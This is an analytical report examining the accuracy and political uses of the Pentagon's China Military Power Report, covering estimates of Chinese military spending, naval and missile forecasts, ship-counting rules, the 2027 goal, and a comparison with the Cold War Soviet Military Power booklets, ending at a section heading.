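Fravel and colleagues' total of $333 billion at the market exchange rate is near the middle of the Pentagon's range. Leaving out pensions and family support lowers it to $296 billion, below the bottom of the range. Research is the largest item for which China publishes no usable figures. If China spends twice as much on it as Fravel and colleagues assume, the total rises to $368 billion, most of the way to the top of the range. So one decision about what to count, or one unknown amount, can move the estimate by about half the width of the Pentagon's range.

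The agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation because they may not be fully independent. Fravel and colleagues checked their estimates of unpublished items partly against SIPRI's figures, and the Pentagon has also drawn on outside estimates.

### Converting yuan into dollars

In early 2024 a dollar bought about 7.2 yuan on the currency markets. But wages are lower and many goods are cheaper in China than in the United States, so 7.2 yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in the United States. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by comparing the prices of similar goods in different countries. The World Bank's PPP rate for China's whole economy, based on 2017 prices, was 4.2 yuan to the dollar.

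China's announced budget for 2024 was worth $232 billion at the market exchange rate, or 28% of the $825 billion that Congress approved for the Pentagon that year. At 4.2 yuan to the dollar, the same budget was worth $398 billion, or 48%.

A single PPP rate fits a military budget badly because the price difference between China and the United States is much larger for soldiers than for fighter aircraft. Fravel and colleagues compare a US Army sergeant paid about $2,730 a month with a Chinese sergeant paid about 7,300 yuan, which implies a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar for military pay. The World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment is 9.3. By that measure, equipment costs China more than the market exchange rate suggests, partly because Chinese manufacturers rely on imported parts and machine tools.

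Fravel and colleagues therefore use separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment, which raises their total from $333 billion to $471 billion. About $42 billion of the increase is in pensions and family support, which buy no weapons.

The equipment rate is the weakest part of this method. It comes from a World Bank survey of ordinary prices, which may not reflect the cost of a destroyer well in a country that builds more commercial ships than any other. But the Department of Defense notes that China's state-owned arms companies face little competition and have little incentive to cut costs. The right rate for weapons could therefore be above or below the market rate.

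### Comparing like with like

The choice of items matters even more in a comparison with the United States. The top of the Pentagon's range, $377 billion, is 45% of the US Defense Department's 2024 budget of $846 billion. But the Chinese figure includes spending on veterans, while the US figure excludes the Department of Veterans Affairs, which cost $369 billion that year. Adding that department and the Coast Guard raises the US figure to $1,229 billion, and $377 billion is 31% of that.

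Some comparisons are badly wrong because they count different kinds of spending for each country. Fravel and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that China spent 87% as much as the United States. Bartels excluded research from the American budget but used a Chinese total that included extra spending on military research.

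Congress has considered writing this kind of imbalance into law. According to Fravel and colleagues, a June 2023 draft of the China Defense Spending Transparency Act would have counted civilian programmes with military uses for China but not for the United States. It would also have excluded veterans' benefits other than pensions, which are a large part of US spending.

### Revisions between editions

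The Pentagon's estimate has changed a great deal relative to China's announced budget. *China Military Expansion Could Have Global Implications* (Baker, 2008), an article from the Pentagon's press service, gives the top of the 2008 edition's range, and the trade publication Defense Industry Daily gives both ends. *Is DoD Annual Report on China 20/20?* (Minnick, 2008) gives the announced budget for 2007. WISH-TV's *China is aiming to double the size of its nuclear arsenal* gives the 2020 figures.

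| Edition | Year of spending | Announced budget | Estimated total | Multiple of announced budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 2007 | $46 billion | $97–139 billion | 2.1–3.0 |
| 2020 | 2019 | $174 billion | "Could be more than $200 billion" | 1.15 or more |
| 2023 | 2022 | $229 billion | None of its own; cites think tanks | At least 1.3–1.4 |
| 2024 | 2024 | About $236 billion (implied) | $330–450 billion | 1.4–1.9 |
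| 2025 | 2024 | $231 billion | $304–377 billion | 1.3–1.6 |

These multiples do not form a consistent series. In 2008 the Pentagon thought that China spent two to three times what it announced. In 2020 it said only that China spent at least 15% more than it announced. In the 2023 edition the Department of Defense wrote that actual spending "could be significantly higher", but relied on British and European think tanks for numbers. China may have moved some items into its announced budget over these years, but changes in the Pentagon's method could produce the same pattern.

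The last two editions are easier to compare because both estimate spending in 2024. The midpoint of the estimated range fell from $390 billion in the first to about $340 billion in the second. In the 2025 edition's assessment of spending, the Department of Defense doesn't mention the earlier range or explain the change. A plot of the two estimates by publication date would make Chinese spending appear to fall by 13%, although the announced budget rose by 7.2% in 2024.

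A change in currency conversion is the most likely explanation. In the 2024 edition, the Department of Defense based its range on "a survey of multiple models" and wrote that it reflected both market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP). In the 2025 edition, the Department named no conversion method, but its range appears to use market rates. Fravel and colleagues' estimate at market rates, $333 billion, falls within that range, and their PPP estimate, $471 billion, is far above it. If this is right, the Department may have learned little about Chinese spending between the two editions and mainly changed how it measured that spending.

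The 2024 edition is also unclear about which year its spending estimate covers. Its list of key takeaways gives the estimate of $330–450 billion directly after the announced budget for 2023, while the main text gives it for 2024. The Bulwark's *China’s Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around* gave it for 2022 and reported only the top of the range, "roughly $450 billion per year". A year later, the top of the Pentagon's range was $73 billion lower.

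Even the announced budget can mislead when converted to dollars. It grew by 7.2% in yuan from 2022 to 2023, but the dollar figure fell from $229 billion in the 2023 edition to $220 billion in the 2024 edition because the yuan had lost value against the dollar.

### Outside estimates and the limits of spending figures

Most careful outside estimates are close to the Pentagon's latest range, and the outliers have identifiable causes. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists SIPRI's figure of about $318 billion for 2024 and one of about $235 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The second is probably the announced budget at a slightly different exchange rate, since the same institute put China's total spending in 2021 a third above the official figure. At the other extreme, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated $711 billion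 for 2022, a figure that depends heavily on adjustments for Chinese wages and prices. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (December 4, 2026) gave an estimate from the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. China publishes no procurement figure, and a lead of 4% is too small to establish from a single consultancy's estimate. If the consultancy converted yuan at the market rate, using the World Bank's equipment rate instead would cut its figure to roughly $120 billion and put the United States well ahead. It is more plausible that the two countries now spend similar amounts on equipment than that China spends more.

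Spending estimates are good evidence of the rough size of China's military budget. At any figure in the Pentagon's range, China is the world's second-largest military spender, well behind the United States. According to *China's Military in 10 Charts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, China spends about five times as much as Japan. No reasonable choice of which items to count or which exchange rate to use would reverse that order.

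The estimates are also good evidence that China's military spending is rising. CSIS puts it at one-sixth of America's in 2012 and one-third in 2024. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* shows spending rising from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The article calls this nearly a fivefold increase, but it is nearly fourfold. Growth in the announced budget is weaker evidence, because Beijing could move items into or out of the budget without disclosing it.

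Military capability is hard to infer from spending. An annual budget leaves out the earlier decades of spending that built a navy, and for most of those decades the United States spent far more than China. But American forces are spread around the world, while China can concentrate on the seas near its own coast, so China could be stronger around Taiwan even if it spent a third as much.

Counting weapons is a useful check on these estimates. Fravel and colleagues argue that if China spent $700 billion a year, it should have more modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does. This is decent evidence against the highest estimates, but it can't settle whether China spends $304 billion or $377 billion.

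Budgets also don't measure how well an army would fight. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports CSIS's point that China has not fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, when it performed relatively poorly. Some of the money buys equipment that doesn't work. Military spending includes what China paid for the faulty lids on its missile silos, and repairing them adds to the total.

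## Forecasts of ships, missiles and readiness compared with what happened

Scoring a forecast requires a quantity, a date, and an outcome from a source other than the forecast itself. Most forward-looking statements in the China Military Power Report lack at least one of these. In the 2025 edition, for example, the Department of Defense writes that the PLA "almost certainly will continue to develop capabilities" for its modernization goals, and it is hard to see how that could turn out false.

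There appears to be no systematic study of how accurate the report's forecasts have been. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025), a regularly updated background paper, quotes an observer who thinks that most past foreign projections of Chinese military procurement were too low, but the quotation includes no tally. The forecasts below are a small sample, chosen because their outcomes are at least partly known, so they can't give an error rate for the whole report.

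### The size of the navy

The Pentagon's most precise forecasts are of China's "battle force", which means warships, submarines, amphibious ships and support ships, but not small patrol boats armed with missiles. The figures for the 2021 edition come from the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2022), those for the 2022 edition from an update a month later (Congressional Research Service, 2022), and those for the 2023 edition from *China Naval Modernization* (2023). The first row is a separate forecast by the US Office of Naval Intelligence.

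| Forecast | Ships by 2025 | Ships by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naval intelligence, February 2020 | 400 | 425 |
| 2021 edition | 420 | 460 |
| 2022 edition | 400 | 440 |
| 2023 edition | 395 | 435 |
| 2024 edition | 395 | 435 |

In every edition, the Department expected China to add exactly 40 ships between 2025 and 2030. It seems to have lowered the 2030 figure only because it had lowered the 2025 one. Naval intelligence had expected 25 more ships over the same five years.

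The size of China's navy at the end of 2025 is only roughly known. Ma wrote in November 2026 that it had more than 400 ships and was a third bigger than the American fleet, but didn't say which ships were counted. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge* expects the US Navy to have about 287 ships in 2026, and a third more than that is about 380. If China's true battle force at the end of 2025 was between 380 and 400 ships, the forecasts of 395 and 400 were within about 5%, and the 2021 edition's forecast of 420 was 5–11% too high. The error in forecast growth was larger. Naval intelligence put the fleet at 360 ships in 2020, so the 2021 edition forecast that China would add 60 ships in five years, when it seems to have added between 20 and 40.

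The naval intelligence forecast deserves the most credit because analysts made it almost six years ahead. Forecasting 395 ships was much easier for the Department, which repeated that figure in December 2024, when China already had more than 370 ships and only a year was left in the forecast period.

A forecast total can be right because errors in its parts cancel out. In October 2020 the US Navy forecast China's fleet by type of ship, and these forecasts are easier to check. In the last two rows of the table below, the third column of figures uses the Pentagon's later counts.

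| Type of ship | US Navy count, 2020 | US Navy forecast for 2025 | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 3 | 3 (November 2025) |
| Large amphibious assault ships | 0 | 4 | 4 (2025) |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 41 | 52 | 50 (end of 2023) |
| Frigates and corvettes | 102 | 120 | 99 (end of 2023) |

The first two forecasts were exactly right. China commissioned its third carrier, the Fujian, on November 5, 2025, eight weeks before the forecast period ended, according to Erickson (2026) in *Start 2026 with Most Comprehensive Unclassified Order of Battle*. Naval News' *Reviewing the Chinese Navy in 2025* reports that China also commissioned the fourth assault ship.

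The forecast for frigates and corvettes, the smaller warships, was almost certainly too high. The Pentagon counted 99 of them at the end of 2020 and 99 at the end of 2023, so China would have had to add 21 in the next two years to meet it. Naval intelligence's 2024 guide to the Chinese fleet also suggests the forecast was too high. It listed at least 153 carriers, cruisers, destroyers, frigates and corvettes, Naval Technology reported. In February 2020 naval intelligence had forecast 175 for the end of 2025, and steady growth to that number would have meant 169 at the end of 2024.

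China added larger warships at least as fast as expected. The US Navy forecast 11 more cruisers and destroyers in five years, while the Pentagon's count rose by 17 in three, from 33 to 50. The Navy had started from a count of 41, so part of the Pentagon's increase may be ships the Navy had already counted. Even measured from the Navy's count, China was two ships short of the forecast total of 52 with two years to go.

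A corvette and a cruiser each count as one ship in forecasts of fleet size. Defence Industry Europe notes that Chinese shipyards now concentrate on large ocean-going warships over small coastal ones. A fleet that has fewer ships than forecast could therefore be stronger than the forecasters expected.

An error of 5–11% is respectable for a forecast of a foreign navy's size. China publishes neither a target for the size of its fleet nor a schedule of ships to build and retire. Even in the United States, which publishes both, the navy has often ended up with fewer ships than its plans projected, according to the Congressional Research Service.

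The forecasts become less accurate when others repeat them. Defence Industry Europe writes that Chinese planning reportedly aims for 435 "major surface combatants" by 2030. The number 435 is a Pentagon forecast, not a known Chinese plan, and it includes submarines and support ships. China had about 153 major surface combatants in 2024, so it would have to nearly triple that number in six years to reach 435.

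### A missile that came late

The JL-2 is a ballistic missile that China developed for its Jin-class submarines. In the mid-2000s the Department expected it to become operational between 2007 and 2010. By the 2010 edition, the missile had failed several flight tests and the Department called the date uncertain. The tests succeeded in 2012, and in the 2013 edition the Department expected the missile to be ready that year. It then forecast that China would begin its first nuclear patrols with the JL-2 in 2014, and a year later it changed the forecast to 2015.

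The missile probably entered service between 2013 and 2016, three to six years after the end of the original forecast range. This outcome is less certain than the Fujian's, because the public can photograph an aircraft carrier but knows about submarine patrols mainly from American officials. In this case the Department did publish its revisions, and from 2010 it gave the reason for the delay.

The forecasts in this sample erred in both directions. The Pentagon or the Navy overestimated the JL-2, the frigates and corvettes, and the whole fleet in 2021, and underestimated the nuclear arsenal and perhaps the destroyers. The largest error was the 2020 edition's warhead forecast, which was far too low.

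The errors seem to depend more on what the forecasters could see. The large assault ships took more than 18 months on average from launch to commissioning, according to Naval News, and construction takes even longer. An analyst with satellite images of the shipyards can therefore see many of the ships that will enter service in the next few years. Satellite images can't show whether a missile will pass its tests, or whether China's leaders are about to order hundreds of silos. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern, but it would explain why the carrier forecasts were so accurate.

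There is also reason for caution about longer forecasts. In 2020 the US Navy expected China to have six aircraft carriers in 2040. In the 2025 edition, the Department of Defense writes that the PLA aims to have nine by 2035. Most of those ships do not exist yet, so current shipbuilding provides little evidence for choosing between the two numbers.

### When the counting rule changes

Official American sources give at least three different counts of the ships in China's navy in 2020. Naval intelligence gave 360, which includes support ships but not missile-armed patrol boats. The Pentagon's figures for individual types add up to 348, including the patrol boats but not the support ships. The US Navy's breakdown of October 2020 adds up to 239, because it leaves out the support ships, the patrol boats and the smaller landing ships.

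Comparisons with the American fleet depend heavily on this choice. China passed the US Navy in number of ships in 2014 according to the Congressional Research Service's totals of the Pentagon's figures, and between 2015 and 2020 according to the naval intelligence figures. On the US Navy's narrower list, China was not due to pass until after 2025. Only the naval intelligence figures apply roughly the same rule to both countries. Erickson notes that the US Navy has to count Chinese ships by the formal criteria it uses for its own.

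The Pentagon's own series has breaks too. Its count of Chinese submarines was 56 at the end of 2019, 71 a year later, and 59 at the end of 2022. China is unlikely to have gained 15 submarines in one year and lost 12 in another. In 2022 the Pentagon's total for the main types of combat ship also fell, from 351 to 328. It counted 10 more cruisers, destroyers and frigates, but 24 fewer patrol boats and 12 fewer submarines. In the same year its count of coast guard ships dropped from 224 to 142. Someone who plotted only these totals would think that China had begun to shrink its navy and coast guard.

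Analysts can also disagree about when to start counting a ship. The Pentagon counted three Chinese aircraft carriers at the end of 2023, but the third, the Fujian, did not begin sea trials until May 2024 and joined the fleet 18 months after that. These differences affect how forecasts are scored. In 2020 the US Navy counted four Chinese ballistic missile submarines and forecast six for 2025, but the Pentagon already counted six at the end of 2020, so by the Pentagon's count China reached the forecast number five years early.

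The satellite figures in the 2025 edition have the same problem within a single document. The Department writes that China had "more than 359" intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites as of January 2024. Four pages later, it writes that China launched 67 more during 2024, bringing the total to more than 500. But 359 plus 67 is 426, which leaves at least 74 satellites unexplained if the first figure is close to the true one. Any satellites that stopped working or fell out of orbit during the year would widen the gap.

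The two passages may count different things. The first refers to China's surveillance satellite "fleet" and the second to satellites "capable" of surveillance, which might include satellites with another main purpose. Leaving out commercial satellites would not explain the difference, because the first figure includes more than 100 commercial Jilin-1 imaging satellites. The drafters may also have taken the two numbers from different agencies, or put a January 2024 date on older data. It is less likely that "more than 359" means 433, which would make the sum work, because nobody would normally describe 433 that way.

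The choice greatly affects the apparent trend. Starting from 359, growth in 2024 is 19% based on launches alone and 39% based on the two published totals. Satellites are much easier to count than warheads because governments and amateurs track objects in orbit. If the drafters had stated their rule, outsiders could probably have checked the number.

### What the 2027 goal means

The best-known date in the report is 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding. Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) calls it perhaps the most important and most misunderstood year in U.S.-China relations. The rule used above can't score this date, which has no quantity attached.

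China's public goal for 2027 is to speed up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", which roughly means modern equipment, networks and AI. The Department of Defense writes that China's military leaders set the goal internally in late 2019, a year before announcing it, and that Beijing has not revealed significant parts of what it requires. The link to a war over Taiwan is therefore partly the Department's inference. In the body of the 2025 edition, the Department writes that the goal of "strategic decisive victory" *likely* requires the PLA to be able to win a conflict at acceptable cost, and that the PLA *probably* measures this ability against a war over Taiwan in which the United States takes part. The executive summary omits both "likely" and "probably".

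It helps to separate goals, capabilities and intentions. A goal is what China's leaders have told the PLA to be able to do, a capability is what the PLA could do against a particular opponent, and an intention is what the leaders have decided to do. William Burns, then director of the CIA, distinguished the goal from the intention in 2023, when he said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that or any other year.

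Much of the disagreement among specialists is about different items on this list:

- **The goal.** Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, reads the 2025 edition as describing a relentless deadline for capabilities against Taiwan, which the PLA is still pursuing in spite of the purges of its leaders.
- **The capability.** Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, argues that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to do so soon, as War on the Rocks (2026) reported.
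- **The intention.** An article in China Leadership Monitor argues that Beijing treats Taiwan mainly as a political problem and has shown little interest in risking a war.

All three could be right. Xi may have set the deadline, the PLA may miss it, and Beijing may have no plan to attack either way.

Some specialists disagree directly over what the PLA is for. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes a range of views. At one end, scholars think that the PLA can't overcome its cultural and organizational problems, or that its overriding purpose of protecting Communist Party rule holds it back. Lawfare carried a related argument, that many armed forces parade advanced weapons to stir national pride and warn off rivals, although wars between states are rare. US intelligence counted about five such wars in 2023, against some 60 civil wars. Tirk's title states the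 opposite view of the PLA's purpose. Counting ships doesn't settle the disagreement, since a government might buy the same destroyers for prestige or for war. Exercises are somewhat better evidence, and in 2024 the PLA twice practised encircling Taiwan at short notice.

Intentions are the hardest to forecast, because a few people can change them quickly. In its first *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2000), the Department of Defense wrote that China had "no ambitions to establish a military presence" in Europe, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa. That may well have been true in 2000, but Congress had asked about the next 20 years, and in 2017 the PLA opened a base in Djibouti, on the African coast. The 2025 edition lists access to Africa's Atlantic and Indian Ocean coasts among China's aims.

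Outsiders will not be able to tell at the end of 2027 whether China has met its goal. If no war has begun by then, the PLA may or may not be ready, and Beijing will very probably announce success either way. Readiness also depends on the strength of China's opponents. The war with Iran has used up a great many American munitions, which makes a war over Taiwan easier for China to win even if the PLA hasn't changed.

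Goals, capabilities and intentions affect each other. A decision to attack would depend on what Xi believes the PLA can do. The result would depend on its actual capabilities, which Xi could greatly overestimate if officers exaggerate their readiness.

### Corruption and readiness

There is good evidence that PLA officers have exaggerated. In March 2024 General He Weidong criticized poor equipment and false reports to the leaders of the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. General He was a vice chairman of the commission. A year later the authorities reportedly detained him in the anti-corruption campaign.

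The Department of Defense reports in the 2025 edition that, in that campaign, the authorities had removed or were investigating eight of the 42 military officers who joined the party's Central Committee in October 2022. They had also removed senior leaders in every PLA regional command, and had removed or were investigating at least 26 current and former managers of state-owned arms companies.

Corruption can make a count of equipment misleading even when the count is correct. A missile silo with a faulty lid would still be counted as a silo from satellite images. A tally of launched submarines would have included China's first Zhou-class submarine, which, according to the Department, sank at the pier while preparing for sea trials, possibly because of corruption in procurement.

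The Department is less clear about how the removals affect the 2027 goal. It writes that they have "likely" affected progress, but that the size of the effect is hard to judge given the PLA's "continued progress". This is close to circular, because it assumes the progress that is in question. The Department adds that the campaign may disrupt the PLA in the short term and improve it in the long term, which is reasonable but would fit almost any later outcome.

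*Peace Disease*, a CSIS study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), is the most detailed recent account of PLA weaknesses. It is based partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA directly. They argue that equipment alone does not determine how effective a force is in war. Each PLA unit has both a commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions or cause confusion in combat. The navy is weak at finding enemy submarines. The PLA would probably struggle to supply forces far from China and to coordinate its services in a major war. Corruption has also led to fabricated maintenance records and falsified training certificates.

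The Department of Defense writes that China's new surveillance satellites improve the PLA's ability to track American forces and guide long-range missiles to them. But Jones and colleagues think the PLA could have serious trouble finding and hitting targets it has not planned for. A ship moves, so someone has to turn an image into a target, pass it to a missile unit and get permission to fire before the ship has gone too far. The number of satellites, whether 359 or 500, doesn't measure how long this takes. According to Ma, the CSIS researchers also found through interviews that China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

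Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the PLA to balance analyses that concentrate on its improvements, so their study is not a neutral estimate of Chinese strength. Most of the people they interviewed did not want to be named, and foreign personnel see the PLA only in peacetime. Many of the study's conclusions concern what "could" or "would likely" happen, and are no easier to score than the Pentagon's.

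The 2025 edition also contains evidence of improvement. The Department reports that the number of PLA aircraft in Taiwan's air defence identification zone, the airspace where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft, rose from about 1,703 in 2023 to about 2,771 in 2024. The PLA had five to nine naval ships around Taiwan on about 75% of days in 2024, compared with 27% in 2022. A force that was hollow throughout would struggle to keep up that pace, which takes working ships and aircraft, trained crews and regular maintenance.

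But a patrol near Taiwan is much easier than a battle. Ma reports that CSIS researchers found that PLA exercises are often scripted or too easy, and that some pilot training is derided in Chinese studies as "nanny-style". An officer whose career can end with one mistake has little reason to try anything difficult. China's air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. American forces have fought far more often, but they too lack recent experience against a major power, so neither side's record helps much in predicting a war between them.

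## Political purpose in public threat reports, from Soviet Military Power to the China report

The Defense Department tells Congress how strong China's forces are, and it also asks Congress for the money to counter them. Some readers therefore suspect threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports. A few bad forecasts aren't enough to prove it, because honest analysts make those too. *Soviet Military Power*, a series of illustrated booklets the Department published from 1981 to 1991, is easier to judge because researchers can now compare its claims about the Soviet armed forces with Soviet documents and declassified American estimates.

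### How the Pentagon made the booklets

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote *Soviet Military Power*. In a short history, DIA (2016) says that Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, and the other NATO defense ministers asked for it. DIA's *Exposing the Truth* traces the report to 1980, before Reagan took office, when senators including the Democrat Ted Kennedy asked after a briefing whether the agency could release intelligence on Soviet forces to the public.

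The White House also used *Soviet Military Power* in Project Truth, a campaign to counter Soviet propaganda and convince European allies of the Soviet threat. A folder in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures"* contains a January 1982 letter to Reagan about the campaign from Charles Wick, who ran the government's information programmes abroad. Wick listed *Soviet Military Power* first among the campaign's products. His agency had broadcast Weinberger's press conference live to Europe by satellite and sent out about 6,000 copies of the report on the day of release. These accounts can both be true, since a senator can ask for better public information and a president can then use it in a campaign.

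DIA analysts drafted the text from secret material. Officials then declassified parts of it and removed whatever would reveal sources and methods. To avoid showing what American satellites could see, the agency's artists painted many of the Soviet weapons and bases. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Military Power* (1984) acknowledges in a note that the illustrations were "not precise in every detail". The paintings are poor evidence because readers can't tell which details the artists copied from photographs and which they guessed.

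Other agencies did not have to agree to the text of *Soviet Military Power*. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, Garthoff writes that DIA consulted CIA analysts only informally. He calls the result a public information publication, not an intelligence product, and thinks the Defense Department "selected and embellished" the data to make the Soviet threat look larger and rally support for the American buildup.

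Weinberger was fairly open about this purpose. According to DIA, he praised the series for "developing support for the much-needed modernization of our armed forces", and in the preface to the 1984 edition he called an appreciation of the threat "the basis and the rationale for our defense program". The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon's new book of Soviet military might* reported that he denied timing the first edition to discourage cuts in defence spending. But Reagan was about to decide on the B-1 bomber and the MX missile, and he announced both decisions three days after the release. This political purpose is a reason to check the reports' numbers, though it doesn't make them false.

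### What the comparisons left out

Defence analysts complained in 1981 that the first edition of *Soviet Military Power* did not compare Soviet forces with American ones, or the Warsaw Pact with NATO. Some of these critics wanted a strong defence. In *The Failure to Defend Defense*, Cordesman and Schemmer argued that the government had to do more than show that Soviet forces were growing, and faulted Weinberger for failing to "strike the proper military balance".

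Even the total size of the Soviet armed forces depended on what the Department counted. Weinberger put it at more than 4.8 million people. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put it at about 3.66 million, leaving out some 500,000 internal security, railway and construction troops. Adding those troops still leaves a gap of about 640,000.

By 1984 the Department had added comparisons with NATO and a list of American nuclear forces. That was a real improvement, but the choice of what to compare still mattered. One chart of the two countries' "intercontinental-capable" bombers included the Soviet Backfire, a medium bomber that the CIA consistently thought was meant for targets around Europe and Asia, and an American medium bomber, the FB-111. The chart left out the 105 Backfires that belonged to the Soviet navy. On this count, the edition's figures give the Soviet Union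 about 300 bombers and the United States about 325, which looks like near equality. Without the medium bombers, the totals are about 170 for the Soviet Union and 264 for the United States.

The 2025 China report has a similar gap. Its table of contents lists no comparison of Chinese forces with American or allied ones, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn whether a growing PLA is catching up.

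### Checking the claims about lasers

The best-documented exaggeration concerns a Soviet test site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The 1985 edition of the Department of Defense's *Soviet Military Power* said the Soviet Union already had ground-based lasers that "could be used to interfere with US satellites". The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex* reported that the site was central to the campaign to justify Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles.

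In July 1989 the Soviet government let a group of American scientists and members of Congress see the lasers. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes two low-power systems for measuring the distance to a target. One combined 19 five-watt ruby lasers, for a total of 95 watts. The other was a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, but only one or two kilowatts reached the device that aimed the beam. The computers used 1960s technology. The operators had tried to follow a satellite fitted with a reflector but could not do so continuously. Around 1970 the Soviets had built a large underground room nearby for a high-powered laser, but they abandoned the project and the room was empty.

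The visitors concluded that a laser would have to be about 1,000 times as powerful to damage a satellite in orbit. The Pentagon's spokesman disagreed, saying that the lasers could do significant damage to a satellite and that the visitors' videotape "just confirms what we have been saying for four years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The claim about damage is stronger than the 1985 claim about interference, which is easier to defend because dazzling a satellite's sensors takes far less power than damaging the satellite.

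There are fair objections to relying on one visit. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that the group saw only part of a much larger military programme. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, adds that the Soviets had two years between the proposal and the visit to remove equipment. He also cites the 1987 launch of Polyus, which he describes as a one-megawatt laser. Polyus never reached orbit, and other histories describe it as a mock-up without a working laser.

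Soviet documents are better evidence because they weren't written for American visitors. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of a senior adviser on the Soviet arms industry. They show that the laser programmes were real and that one, begun in 1976, aimed to put an anti-satellite laser in space. By 1984 it had produced no hardware because it lacked a suitable laser. After Reagan announced his initiative in 1983, a Soviet commission concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

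In 1985 the Department forecast that the Soviets could have prototype ground-based lasers for missile defence by the late 1980s, which the commission judged more than ten years too early. The Department also wrote, correctly, that deployment was "not likely in this century", but said the Soviets could be ready to deploy by the early to mid-1990s if they skipped some tests and accepted a significant risk of failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seeking 'Star Wars' Monopoly, Weinberger Says* put this earlier deployment date in its second paragraph, so the public mainly heard the alarming alternative.

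Other claims in the booklets hold up better.

| Claim, with year of edition | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The Soviet Union had 235 Backfire bombers (1984) | Garthoff gives the same number |
| The Blackjack heavy bomber could be in service in 1987 (1984) | Garthoff dates the first few to 1988 |
| A new radar in Siberia broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences (1985) | American visitors agreed in 1988, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted it in 1989 |
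| The Soviets were developing missile defences that they could deploy quickly (1985) | Podvig found such a project in Soviet documents, but no commitment to deploy it |

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* reports that the visitors to the Siberian radar, near Krasnoyarsk, thought it could give early warning of missiles but could not direct a defence against them. So the Department was right about the violation, but those who feared that the radar was for fighting a nuclear war were probably wrong. In this small sample, the booklets were more reliable on how many weapons existed than on what new technology could soon do.

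### The spending estimate that shrank

American officials under both Carter and Reagan warned that Soviet military spending was growing by 4–5% a year. In 1982 CIA analysts concluded that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2%, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending 1973-82* put growth at about 6% a year up to 1976 and under 2% afterwards. Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* reported that a confidential NATO study had found a similar slowdown.

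Soviet spending would have risen by about 30% between 1976 and 1982 at 4.5% a year, but by only about 13% at 2% a year.

The CIA quietly gave Congress the new figures in 1983. Garthoff writes that Weinberger and other officials stopped mentioning Soviet spending growth. Weinberger's preface to the April 1984 edition of *Soviet Military Power* still described "staggering quantities" of weapons and a continuing buildup, and didn't mention a slowdown. Leaving out better information that the government already had is stronger evidence of political purpose than the original overestimate, which the CIA had also made.

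DIA, which wrote the booklets, estimated a smaller slowdown than the CIA did. For 1983 and 1984, the CIA put growth in spending on weapons at about 1% a year and DIA put it at 3–4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. One would expect this difference if DIA leaned towards the interests of the Defense Department, which buys American weapons. But the estimates also covered different things, since DIA added up the cost of 350 major weapon systems while the CIA tried to cover all military purchases.

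Despite the slowdown, Soviet spending was still high enough to keep modernizing Soviet forces, according to the CIA's view quoted in Kaplan (1985), *CIA study shows 2% rise in Soviet military budget*. Garthoff also thinks the CIA's estimate that military spending took up 15–17% of the Soviet economy was almost certainly too low. American analysts therefore overestimated how fast Soviet spending was rising and underestimated how heavily it weighed on the economy. Both errors made the Soviet Union look better able to sustain an arms race than it was.

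After the Cold War, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office examined the Pentagon's case for new nuclear weapons, a broader subject than the booklets. Chelimsky (1993), in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, told the Senate that the Pentagon had overstated the danger of a Soviet strike on American missile silos. The Pentagon had left out the submarines and bombers that could retaliate and the warning systems that would detect an attack. It had also assumed the highest estimates of the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of Soviet missiles. Several uncertain quantities are much less likely to all have their worst plausible values than any one of them is.

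Cahn (1993), a former arms-control official, read the audit as proof that military officials had exaggerated to win a larger budget. Chelimsky's testimony supports the claim of exaggeration but doesn't establish the motive.

### The Soviet reply

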